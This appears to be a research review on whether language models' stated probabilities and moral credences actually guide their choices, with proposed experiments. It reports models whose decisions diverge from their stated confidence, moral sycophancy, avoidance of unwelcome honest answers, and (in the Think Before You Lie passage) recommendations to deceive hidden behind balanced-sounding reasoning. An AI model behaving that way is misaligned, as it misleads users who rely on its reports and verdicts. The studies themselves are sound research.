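In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Khurram Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In separate conversations, the models chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The team assumed only that a model's chance of choosing an action depends on its beliefs and on how good the action would be if the patient were ill or healthy. Softmax choosers fit this description, as do many less exact ones. The team made no assumption about how bad a model considers each mistake.

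Under this assumption, a reported probability that guides decisions should meet two conditions. One is sufficiency, which means that once we know the reported probability, knowing the action doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses 50 of the 100.

| | Ill among the 50 diagnosed | Ill among the other 50 |
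|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency holds | 15 | 15 |
| Sufficiency fails | 24 | 6 |

In the second row, the model gave everyone the same probability, 30%, but its choices still partly separate the ill from the healthy. It must have used information that wasn't reflected in the probability it reported.

The other condition is monotonicity, but with three actions it isn't obvious where deferring belongs in the order. Yamin's team therefore sorted the patients into five groups by reported probability and looked for a way to score the actions from 0 to 1 so that the average score rose from each group to the next. A model violates monotonicity only if the average falls somewhere under every possible scoring.

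Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model meets both conditions, the data collected can't distinguish it from a nearly rational agent that believes the reported probability. This doesn't prove that the model believes it, since a sophisticated model could misreport on purpose. A model that acts at random also meets sufficiency and the weak form of monotonicity, because its choices never move in the wrong direction. The choices are evidence that the report guides them only if they clearly shift in the right direction as the reported probability changes.

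### Results on four medical tasks

The four tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. The team tested four model settings on each task and rejected sufficiency in all 16 combinations. To measure how much information the reports left out, the team then predicted the patients' true condition from the report alone and from the report plus the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the prediction error, averaged over the tasks.

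| Model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

Adding the action clearly reduced the error in only 8 of the 16 combinations, so the stronger models' reports usually left out little that their actions revealed. The exception was the heart disease task, where adding the action reduced the error by 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22.4% for DeepSeek R1.

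The models did better on monotonicity. Choices clearly moved in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations. In another 6, they may have stayed the same between some groups but didn't move the wrong way. The only violation was by Llama 4 Scout on the fever task.

A model can fail the sufficiency test even if it reports its beliefs honestly. Suppose it underestimates how much age raises the risk of heart disease. Among patients it gives a 30% probability of disease, the older ones will be ill more often. If it also diagnoses older patients more readily because it treats a missed diagnosis as worse for them, its diagnoses will help predict who is ill, even among patients given the same probability. Yamin's team rules out this case by assuming that the value of an action depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill.

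### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder take a different approach. They infer a single number, which they call a latent belief, from many of a model's answers and use it to predict the model's other answers. Their method has four steps.

1. **Collect many answers about each case.** There are 500 cases in each of three domains. The model judges whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social-science experiment had the higher average result. Each case comes with 16 separate questions. One asks for a probability, two ask for one of five categories, and 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
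2. **Put the same stakes in different words.** Twelve of the 13 decisions come in matched sets of three, which state a probability threshold, the costs of the two errors or the terms of a bet.
3. **Fit the latent belief.** The statistical model assumes that each case has one latent belief and that the reported probabilities scatter around it. For each decision question, it estimates the latent belief at which the language model is equally likely to act or not, and how sharply its choices change around that point.
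4. **Predict answers that were left out.** On cases not used for fitting, Smolin and Wilder infer the latent belief from the three probability reports and predict the 13 decisions, then do the reverse.

An agent that maximises expected value should treat the three entries in each row of this table alike:

| Stated threshold for screening | Points won on the bet if the patient is ill (1 point lost if not) | Cost of missing an ill patient, relative to screening a healthy one |
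|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 | 19 times |

The thresholds come from the earlier rule for a promise with unequal losses. For example, losses of 2 and 1 give a threshold of 1/(1 + 2), or one third.

The fitted rule for each decision can be written in terms of odds, where a probability of 0.2 has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25:

odds of acting = (odds of the latent belief / odds of the fitted threshold)^b

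The exponent *b* sets how sharply the language model's choices respond to its latent belief. It must be positive, so the predicted screening rate always rises with that belief. If the fitted threshold is 0.2 and *b* is 2, the language model should screen a patient in about 17% of runs when its latent belief is 0.1, half when it is 0.2, and about 88% when it is 0.4. The predictions would be poor if a language model's choices didn't rise with a single number in roughly this way.

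Smolin and Wilder score the predictions by the share of pairs of cases put in the right order, where guessing would give 0.5. The predictions were good for the most capable of the nine models, with scores between about 0.8 and 0.95, but scores were much lower for weak models. Allowing two latent numbers per case, or more flexible curves, made almost no difference. For the strongest models, a rule fitted on two domains and two ways of wording the stakes also predicted decisions well in the third domain with the third wording.

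In the best models, one reported probability recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. For example, if all the other answers put 90% of pairs in the right order, the reported probability alone put 87% in the right order, and chance is 50%, the share is 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. In weak models, the reported probability was a worse summary, and the latent belief itself predicted less.

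A model can choose predictably without following the stated stakes. One that accepts the 2-to-1 bet only when its latent belief is above 0.6 is perfectly predictable, but it turns down good bets when the belief is between one third and 0.6. Smolin and Wilder therefore also compared the fitted thresholds with the ones in the prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the stated ones under all three wordings. Those of Qwen3 32B and especially Gemma 3 4B were further off, and weaker models' thresholds shifted when only the wording changed.

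### What the good predictions leave open

All 16 prompts tell the model to reason before it answers, and the 12 decisions with stated stakes make clear that the event's probability matters. A model can therefore work out a probability in its reasoning and compare it with the threshold. This ability is important, but a model may not use it when nobody mentions probabilities or stakes, as in most moral dilemmas.

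Language models' choices can also be predicted without any reported probability. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fitted simple behavioural models to language models' choices between two options, each described by four graded attributes, and the fitted models predicted new choices well. This is evidence that the language models have stable priorities, but not that those priorities are linked to a stated credence. Smolin and Wilder's result on the single reported probability is stronger evidence of such a link because the probability and the decisions come from separate prompts.

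Smolin and Wilder also ran a sufficiency test, and capable models' violations averaged less than 5% of the rate at which the event occurred. Their test was easier than the medical one run by Yamin and colleagues, where the results looked worse. Smolin and Wilder used the latent belief inferred from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested, instead of the single number the model reported.

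In another experiment, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason through the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. Probabilities also predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. A model that says 60% in one conversation may reason its way to 75% in the next and act on that. Some mismatches between credences and choices collected in separate conversations therefore reflect unstable beliefs rather than a failure to use them.

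### Why earlier betting tests found worse results

These results seem to conflict with the poor betting results of Pal and colleagues. However, Pal's models were older and weaker, and Smolin and Wilder also found weak links between belief and action in small models. The tasks also differed, since Smolin and Wilder's models only had to accept or decline a bet on stated terms, without comparing their probability with a market's or deciding how much to stake.

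Smolin and Wilder's method is also more lenient. Their predictions allow a separate threshold for each question, so a model that consistently misreads the odds can still score well. But their strongest models came close to the stated thresholds, so leniency can't account for the whole improvement. No study has changed the model, the task and the method one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.

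Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, provide a cleaner comparison because they tested the same model with and without reasoning. They gave models tables of past cases from which the true probability of an outcome could be calculated, then asked separately for a probability and for decisions with stated costs. They split the loss from bad decisions into the part caused by wrong beliefs and the part caused by not acting on the reported belief.

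For example, suppose the true probability of illness is 0.3 and failing to treat an ill patient is four times as bad as treating a healthy one. The expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for treating and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for not treating, so not treating is worse by 0.5.

| Reported probability | Decision | Loss from wrong belief | Loss from not acting on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Treat | 0 | 0 |
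| 0.1 | Don't treat | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Don't treat | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | Treat | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the two parts cancel, so the model makes the right decision. But it can't have reached that decision by applying the stated costs to the probability it reported.

On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors that led to a loss at any threshold, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. On harder problems, these models lost mainly because their beliefs were wrong. GPT-5.5 without reasoning failed to act on its reported beliefs even on the simplest problems. When the prompt supplied the probability, it still chose the action that probability implied only 87.0% to 89.9% of the time, while with medium reasoning it did so reliably.

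Much of the gap between this model's beliefs and actions came from not reasoning before the decision. Many moral studies ask for an immediate single-letter answer, so they may understate how closely a model's choices would follow its credences after reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson's OLMo-3 model likewise acted more in line with its moral judgements when it could reason first.

Sun's team also trained models on these tasks. Rewarding accurate probabilities made them more accurate but did not necessarily improve the decisions. When the team rewarded good decisions instead, the decisions improved without a matching improvement in the probabilities.

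### When models can decline to answer

Abstention experiments test whether a model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models exam questions and told them the scoring rule. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ as high as 100. To maximise its expected score, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

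On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 51%, so it should have abstained on most questions. Its decisions matched its stated confidence in only 19% of cases. Across the ten models, this share ranged from 12% to 62%. A high share isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model that claims to be nearly certain of everything is consistent when it answers everything.

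Wang's team applied the formula to the models' stated confidence after the fact. This raised GPT-5 nano's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to −0.004. All ten models improved, so their stated confidence contained information they hadn't used in their decisions. But even with the formula, no model reached 0, the score for abstaining on every question, because their stated confidence was too high.

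Explicitly telling models to abstain if they weren't confident enough made almost no difference. The basic prompt, which told models to provide their "best answer" and state a confidence, may have encouraged answering, but its wording can't be the main explanation.

Other models abstain readily, but not more often when the confidence required to answer rises. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 90% should have produced more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent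 with a fixed level of confidence in the answer.

Moon also tested whether the models failed to apply the threshold because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. The prompt stated the probability that a proposed answer was correct, for example 70%. A model that follows the rule should give that answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. The models averaged 0.037 on a measure where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A model that responded only gradually to the threshold would also score well below 1, but a score of 0.037 means these small models barely responded to it, even when the prompt gave the probability.

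Larger models respond more to the threshold. According to Moon, four frontier models in a study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

However, model strength can't explain all of these results. Gemini 3 Flash made no serious errors on the simple problems of Sun and colleagues, yet it barely reacted to Wang's penalties. Its reasoning settings may have differed between the two studies, but so did the tasks. In Sun's problems, the model only had to work out the decision, and the probability concerned data in the prompt. In Wang's, it also had to solve an exam question, and the probability concerned its own answer. Moon cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models made better choices about whether to answer when that decision was posed alone. So a model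 may be able to apply a threshold but fail to do so while also doing another task.

### Evidence that confidence causes abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report a more positive result in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first asked models 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions without an option to abstain. They measured confidence by the token probability of the chosen answer, rescaled to fit how often such answers were right, and separately by a verbal rating in one of ten classes. Then they asked the same questions with an option to abstain.

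GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its rescaled token probability was about 77%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely. Once confidence was taken into account, the difficulty of the question did little to help predict abstention. In all four models analysed, adding the verbal rating to the token probability improved predictions of abstention, although the rating was worse than the token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

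To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, Kumaran's team changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it answered. They took the difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity on new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence.

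This shows that the internal pattern affects abstention, but the pattern may represent a tendency to abstain as well as doubt about the answer, because the team selected the questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining. The same problem affects the estimate that 67% of the effect came from shifts in confidence, because the team counted a fall in the probability of abstaining as part of those shifts.

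In a last phase, the models were told to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. The fitted model implies that it was equally likely to answer or abstain at roughly these thresholds:

| GPT-4o's confidence | Threshold for an agent that follows the rule | GPT-4o's threshold |
|---|---|---|
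| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% |
| 100% | 100% | 82% |

The wording may explain part of this caution. Abstaining in this phase meant asking an "oracle" model for advice, which might be sensible even when confidence is fairly high.

The positive result also depends on which models and prompts the team used. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Gemma 3 27B hardly reacted to GPT-4o's prompt at most thresholds, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Confidence seems to guide abstention once a prompt gets a model to abstain selectively, but the study doesn't show that models do this under ordinary prompts. Its findings are therefore easier to reconcile with those of Wang and colleagues, whose models almost never abstained.

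### Confidence as readiness to commit

If stated confidence helps predict abstention but is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, it may not be mainly an estimate of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested this possibility in eight models, four of which reasoned before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told that another decision would follow. It was then shown its answer again and chose whether to send it to a user or reply "I don't know".

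Kumaran measured how well the rating separated answers the model later sent from those it withheld, and how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. On both measures, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The score for sent versus withheld answers was higher by 0.16 on average, and it was higher in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and test. When token probabilities were used instead of the rating, the two scores were almost the same.

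A model's confidence can predict its decisions better than it predicts correctness even when the model reports that confidence honestly and acts on it, so a gap like this doesn't by itself show a problem. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and it withholds every answer below 70%. Its confidence then predicts its decisions perfectly, but it can't predict correctness perfectly, because three in ten of its 70% answers are wrong.

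To separate the two explanations, Kumaran removed the part of the verbal ratings that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted which answers the model would withhold, with a median score of 0.64, but its median score for predicting correctness was 0.49. This suggests that the ratings partly reflect a willingness to commit to an answer that has little to do with the evidence for it. This conclusion assumes that token probabilities measure that evidence well, which is less plausible for reasoning models.

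The readiness also seems to exist before the model is asked to act on it. Kumaran used the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered to predict whether it would later withhold the answer, with a score of 0.94. The score for predicting whether the answer was right was 0.66. Changing the activity associated with verbal confidence, but not with token probabilities, changed how often the model withheld answers.

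These findings suggest that a model's stated confidence can help predict its behaviour even when it is a poor guide to the truth, which is encouraging for moral questions. But a model that reports 90% confidence that breaking a promise is right may be expressing its readiness to defend that verdict rather than a credence of 0.9. Giving a user that verdict is also a different act from breaking the promise.

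### What carries over to moral questions

The sufficiency test can't be applied to moral questions because it needs a known outcome, which moral questions and moral bets both lack. For the same reason, researchers can't measure a moral version of Sun's loss from wrong beliefs or Kumaran's score for correctness.

Monotonicity does carry over to moral dilemmas, as long as their stakes are similar. A violation across a mixed set of dilemmas would be weaker evidence than the fever result for Llama 4 Scout, because the stakes vary much less between patients with the same disease than between a broken promise and a preventable death.

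Researchers could also apply the method of predicting answers across tasks to moral choices. They could ask the model how likely it is that breaking the promise is right, how acceptable breaking it would be, what it would advise a friend to do and what it would choose itself. After several hundred cases, they could compare how well the choices are predicted by the stated credence alone and by all the other answers together. If the credence recovered 90% of the predictive performance, as in Smolin and Wilder's best models, it would summarize well whatever guides the choices. If it recovered only 20%, the model would have stable moral leanings that its stated credence mostly failed to express.

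Even a high share wouldn't prove that the latent number is a moral credence. It could equally be how strongly the model favours an act, which mixes certainty with importance. Smolin and Wilder reduce this problem by stating how bad each error would be, but it is unclear whether matched stakes can be stated for moral cases. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) instead takes a model's reported probabilities as given and infers from its choices how much weight it puts on each error. Because of the identification problem, its results are only as reliable as those reports.

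Good results on factual questions may not extend to moral ones. In Kim and Flanigan's tests of social pressure, models held more firmly to answers with higher token probabilities, but only on factual questions. A model that passes all the factual tests therefore still needs testing on moral cases.

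## What a mismatch shows about verbal uncertainty

Suppose a model states a credence of 0.6 that breaking a promise is right, then breaks it in all 100 runs. It may always choose the option it considers likelier to be right, or it may consider wrongly keeping the promise a worse mistake than wrongly breaking it. The format of the options may have produced the unanimous choice, the model may use the confidence scale in a distorted way, or it may have answered a different question when it gave the number. The 0.6 may also be only a way of speaking that the model learned in training. The uncertainty is purely verbal only in that last case, and the mismatch alone isn't enough to distinguish it from the others.

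### When the credence really is 0.6

A model that always chooses the likelier option should change its choice when its credence crosses 0.5. A researcher could test this by varying how strongly the friend hinted that the promise no longer mattered. If the model breaks the promise when it states 0.55 or 0.6 and keeps it when it states 0.4 or 0.45, its choice rule explains the original mismatch. If it breaks the promise at every stated credence, the rule alone doesn't explain the mismatch. The change could be gradual. On factual questions, GPT-4o shifted gradually from abstaining to answering around the 77% threshold that Kumaran and colleagues inferred from its choices.

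Unequal stakes would change the credence at which a model switches choices. A model that regards wrongly keeping the promise as twice as bad as wrongly breaking it should break it whenever its credence that breaking it is right exceeds one third, so it would still break the promise at 0.4 but not at 0.3. This explanation gains support if adding further downsides to the chosen option changes the choice, and otherwise loses support.

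*Right vs. Right* (2024), an early study, tried something similar by adding a bad consequence to the option a model had chosen and a good one to the alternative. GPT-4o, the most stable model, changed its choice in only 5.6% of scenarios. If a model is 60% confident in one option and the stakes start out equal, it should switch once wrongly choosing that option becomes more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly choosing the other. GPT-4o was therefore probably either much more than 60% confident in most of the scenarios or not very responsive to consequences. We can't tell which, because the study has no stated credences.

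### When the measurement is at fault

A model that favours the first option or the word "yes" can make the same choice in every run just because the researcher uses only one format. If it breaks the promise in 100% of runs when that option comes first but 30% when it comes second, the format explains much of the mismatch. The format doesn't explain the mismatch if the model still makes the same choice with the order reversed, with new labels and in a free-text answer.

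The confidence number a model states may itself be unreliable. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models how confident they were in their answers to factual and mathematical questions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 in 68.4% of cases, but was right in only 79% of those.

That distortion makes models sound too sure, whereas the mismatch would need a model that is nearly certain but answers 60. This could still happen if models default to different numbers for moral questions, and changing the scale would help to test this. On a scale from 0 to 73, one of the unusual ranges Dai and Wang tried, a credence of 0.6 should come out as 44. A model that answers 60 again is probably repeating a default number, since 60 out of 73 would mean a credence of 0.82. Stretching or squeezing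 the scale also keeps cases in the right order, so it can't explain a model that breaks promises less often when it states a higher number.

The model may instead have taken the request for a credence as a question about what people think. Models do distinguish such questions when the prompt makes the difference clear. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* gives an example in which someone's best friend breaks into a house and steals the valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend is right but that people don't do it. In the promise case, a researcher could ask separately how likely it is that breaking the promise is right, that most people would approve and that the model would do it. If the answers are 95%, 60% and 100% respectively, the original 60% was probably about public opinion. If the model still gives 60% when asked explicitly about rightness, this explanation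 becomes much less likely.

### When hedging is a manner of speaking

If the 60% is a learned way of talking about morality, it should depend more on the topic and the listener than on the details of the case. The model might give about the same number whether the reasons for breaking the promise were strong or weak, but choose differently in the two cases. This explanation would be less likely if the number rose and fell with the strength of the reasons and predicted the model's choices in new conversations.

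Hedging in prose is a weak sign of error, even on factual questions. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined models' unprompted expressions of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. But models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, and they also hedged 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

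A model can discuss a moral dilemma in balanced language and still choose firmly. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty costs money, such as one where crediting a teammate means losing a raise. The models' reasoning often read like an even-handed list of pros and cons. The team cut off Gemma 3 27B's reasoning before it revealed the decision and had another model predict what Gemma would recommend. That model correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations and 53% of the deceptive ones. Yet Gemma gave its final recommendations a probability above 0.9 in both groups.

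The reasoning was more informative than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the 53% as no better than chance. A reader who was guessing would also have predicted deception for about half of the honest texts, but the reader did so for only about 3% of them. Still, nearly half of the texts that ended in a recommendation to deceive led the reader to predict honesty.

Numbers may be more informative than prose. Kumaran used verbal ratings and token probabilities together to predict which factual answers four models would later withhold. The more useful type of verbal rating alone accounted for a median of 34% of the variation that the measures could explain. When he predicted correctness instead, the verbal ratings added a median of only about 2%. So on factual questions, a stated number helps predict whether a model will withhold an answer, even if it is a poor guide to whether the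 answer is correct. This may not hold for moral questions. The small Llama model in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* attached a number to every reply, even when it made no definite choice.

### Training a model to sound decisive

Training can change both hedging and decisiveness without improving moral judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a small Gemma 4 model trained on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. A logic solver had checked that no action could satisfy both duties in a dilemma. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, compared them in pairs and was rewarded for the ones it judged better.

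| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect answers to people seeking advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Choices that flipped when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct answers about the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Moral sycophancy here means siding with whoever tells the story, even when the model is given the same conflict from each side. The trained model was more direct and more consistent, but it sided with the narrator almost as often as before and did slightly worse at interpreting fables. The model scored its own directness, which may have exaggerated the improvement. When a larger Gemma model rescored the same answers, the share of indirect ones fell by 10.6 percentage points rather than 19.3.

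Counting words that express doubt would have been misleading. After training, the model used "may" and "might" more often, along with "must" and "should", even as its answers became more direct. On the scenarios used to measure order flips, it also recognised ambiguity slightly more often (19.1% of cases, up from 16.0%), while its choices became firmer.

Four carefully chosen examples in the prompt made the untrained model even more decisive. Order flips fell to 2.1% and indirect answers to 0.1%. Moral sycophancy also fell, to 26.8%, but the model now accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. Even randomly chosen examples cut order flips to 4.3%, so a model can evidently become more consistent without learning anything about the moral questions it answers.

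The original hedging may still have reflected real doubt. Indirect answers and order flips both became less common, as they might if training had raised the model's credences. But the fable results give no reason to think that greater confidence would have been justified, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues didn't ask the model for its credences. They also trained only one small model and ran each version of the training once. The study is therefore good evidence that neither hedging nor firmness indicates sound moral judgement, but weaker evidence about whether the hedging reflected any doubt.

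### An experiment that varies the stakes

A researcher can learn more by raising the stakes in known steps and finding where the choice switches. At the start, wrongly breaking the promise and wrongly keeping it each have a loss of 1. The researcher then raises the loss from wrongly breaking it to *r* and leaves the other at 1. With a credence *p* that breaking the promise is right, the expected loss is (1 − p) × r for breaking it and p for keeping it. These are equal when

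r = p / (1 − p), or equivalently p = r / (1 + r).

A model with a credence of 0.6 should therefore stop breaking the promise once *r* passes 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If it keeps breaking the promise until *r* reaches 9, its choices imply a credence of 0.9.

The steps could be 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 20. A switch between 1.4 and 1.6 implies a credence between 0.58 and 0.62, and one between 8 and 10 implies a credence of about 0.9. A model that never switches either has a credence above 0.95 or ignores the stakes.

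Some late switches are more serious than others. Wang and colleagues measured errors on exam questions by the gap between a model's stated confidence and the confidence the penalty required. By this measure, a model that states 0.6 and still breaks the promise when *r* is 2 is off by only 0.07, because the required confidence is 0.67. If it still breaks the promise when *r* is just over 9, it is off by 0.3, because the required confidence is about 0.9.

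Raising the stakes of a moral choice is harder than raising the penalty for a wrong exam answer, because it can also change which option is likely to be right. If the friend would lose a job instead of a pleasant evening, breaking the promise is less likely to be right. The researcher should therefore ask for the model's credence again at every step. If it has dropped to 0.55 by the time *r* is 1.4, the model should already have switched to keeping the promise, because 0.55/0.45 is about 1.2. Alternatively, the researcher can leave the facts unchanged and stipulate in the prompt that wrongly breaking the promise would be *r* times as serious as wrongly keeping it. This should keep the credence steady, but the model may not treat the stipulation as true.

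A switch at 9 has several possible explanations even if the experiment works as planned. Repeating it on questions with different stated credences would help to separate them:

| Explanation | Switch at a stated 0.5 | Switch at a stated 0.6 | Switch at a stated 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated credence guides the choice, with equal starting stakes | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| The model gives wrongly keeping a promise six times the weight | 6 | 9 | 18 |
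| The model states numbers too close to 0.5 | 1 | 9 | Above 9 |
| The stated credence has no bearing on the choice | Any value | 9 | Any value |

### Controls for the stakes experiment

The model should state its credence and make its choice in separate conversations. Two option orders, five wordings and ten runs of each combination make 100 runs per step, or 1,000 for ten steps.

The two orders can give very different switching points. Suppose the model treats whichever option comes first as if its expected loss were 0.4 lower. With a credence of 0.6, it will switch at 2.5 when breaking the promise comes first and at 0.5 when keeping it comes first. Their average is the correct 1.5, but the researcher can calculate it only if the steps extend below 1.

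The experiment also needs a factual question for which the model states 0.6, such as whether the friend has already left town, because the models Wang and colleagues tested barely reacted to penalties even on factual questions. If a model ignores the stakes in both versions, it has a general difficulty with stakes, but if it switches near 1.5 on the factual question and at 9 on the moral one, the problem is specific to its moral numbers or moral weights.

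The closest existing experiment is the main study in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. Nine models acted as agents in three simulated workplaces, where they faced decisions such as whether to stop a chemical leak against instructions and whether to sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. Each scenario had five levels of stakes and five wordings, with 100 runs of every combination at a temperature of 0.7. As the price of the upgrade rose, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it fell from 96% to 2%.

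Averaged across wordings, most models' choices moved in one direction or stayed the same as the stakes rose. Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 on monotonicity, where 1 is perfect. But a model that ignores the stakes also scores 1, and the averages hide the effect of wording. At a fixed level of stakes, rewording a scenario changed how often a model made a given choice by up to 99 percentage points, and for eight of the nine models the change exceeded 50 points in at least one case.

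This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to calculate an implied credence. If a model switches at 1.5 with one wording and at 9 with another, its average switching point doesn't describe its credence under either wording. Researchers should report the results for each wording separately. The study itself can't provide implied credences, because it didn't ask models for credences or express the stakes as ratios of losses.

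### What the experiment still assumes about moral weights

Even a clean switch at 9 implies a credence of 0.9 only if the model weighs harms as the researcher does. Suppose the researcher makes the friend's loss nine times as large, but the model treats the seriousness of a wrong as growing with the square root of the loss. The wrong is then only three times as serious, and the implied credence is 0.75.

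The model's remaining doubt may also come from a moral view on which breaking a promise is equally wrong whether the friend loses an evening or a job. Increasing the friend's loss doesn't raise the stakes under that view, so the model may have no reason to switch.

Absolute prohibitions, such as the deontological ban on torture that *Accounting for Context* mentions, cause the opposite problem. A model that chooses according to a similar ban on breaking promises will keep the promise from the first step.

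The researcher could ask the model to rate how serious each mistake would be under each view. This would replace some assumptions with evidence, but the ratings would also be stated numbers, so they could be distorted in the same ways as the stated credence.

### A choice in a story is also only words

The friend and the stranger exist only in the prompt, and answering "A" breaks no promise. So the supposed mismatch between words and choices may be a mismatch between two kinds of statement, one about the model's confidence and one about which option it would choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *AI Revealed Preferences* to the trolley cases that Gu and colleagues used. They argue that a hypothetical case doesn't reveal a preference, because the model has no reason to think it is really facing the choice.

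In experiments published in August 2026, 20 models had to choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The options were either a shorter and a longer version of the same task, two questions to answer, or two pieces of professional work. Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors.

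The choices between questions are the most relevant to moral confidence. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgement and questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. Hedging may be a milder way of avoiding the same things when a model can't choose another question. A researcher could test this by keeping the promise case fixed and changing only what the user hopes to hear. If the model's stated credence rises from 0.6 to 0.9 when the user would welcome a firm verdict, the credence depends on the user's hopes as well as the promise.

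Making models perform the task doesn't remove the other problems with forced choices. In the experiment with questions, six of the 20 models favoured one position so strongly that they would choose it at least about 76% of the time when the options were otherwise even. The models also didn't state their confidence, and nobody was wronged if they chose to sort fewer words.

A moral version would need a promise that the model can break. For example, the model could promise a user to leave a document unchanged, then find a sentence in it that wrongly blames a colleague. The document it returns would show whether it kept its promise. In separate conversations, the researcher would ask the model for its credence that correcting the sentence is right.

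The objection is also weaker for language models than for people filling in a questionnaire, because much of what models do is write. Someone who asks a model whether to break a promise may act on the answer, so a firm written verdict is already a choice with consequences. Stating 60% confidence and then making the same recommendation every time is a real inconsistency if the user takes the number to mean that the advice could easily have gone the other way. A written choice is weaker evidence, though, of what the model would do if it had to act itself.

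### A match could also come from training

A developer could train a model to state 0.6 and stop breaking the promise at exactly 1.5. The training data might even assign credences to dilemmas at random. The model would then pass the stakes experiment, but it might only have learned which numbers go with which choices.

Whether this matters depends partly on what a credence is. Ramsey held that degrees of belief are dispositions to act. If he was right, a model has a credence when its reports, choices and responses to new reasons fit together in every kind of situation, however it acquired that credence. Training is then a problem only if the match disappears in situations unlike the training data. Someone who thinks uncertainty must also involve a feeling of doubt won't accept any of these experiments as proof that a model is uncertain.

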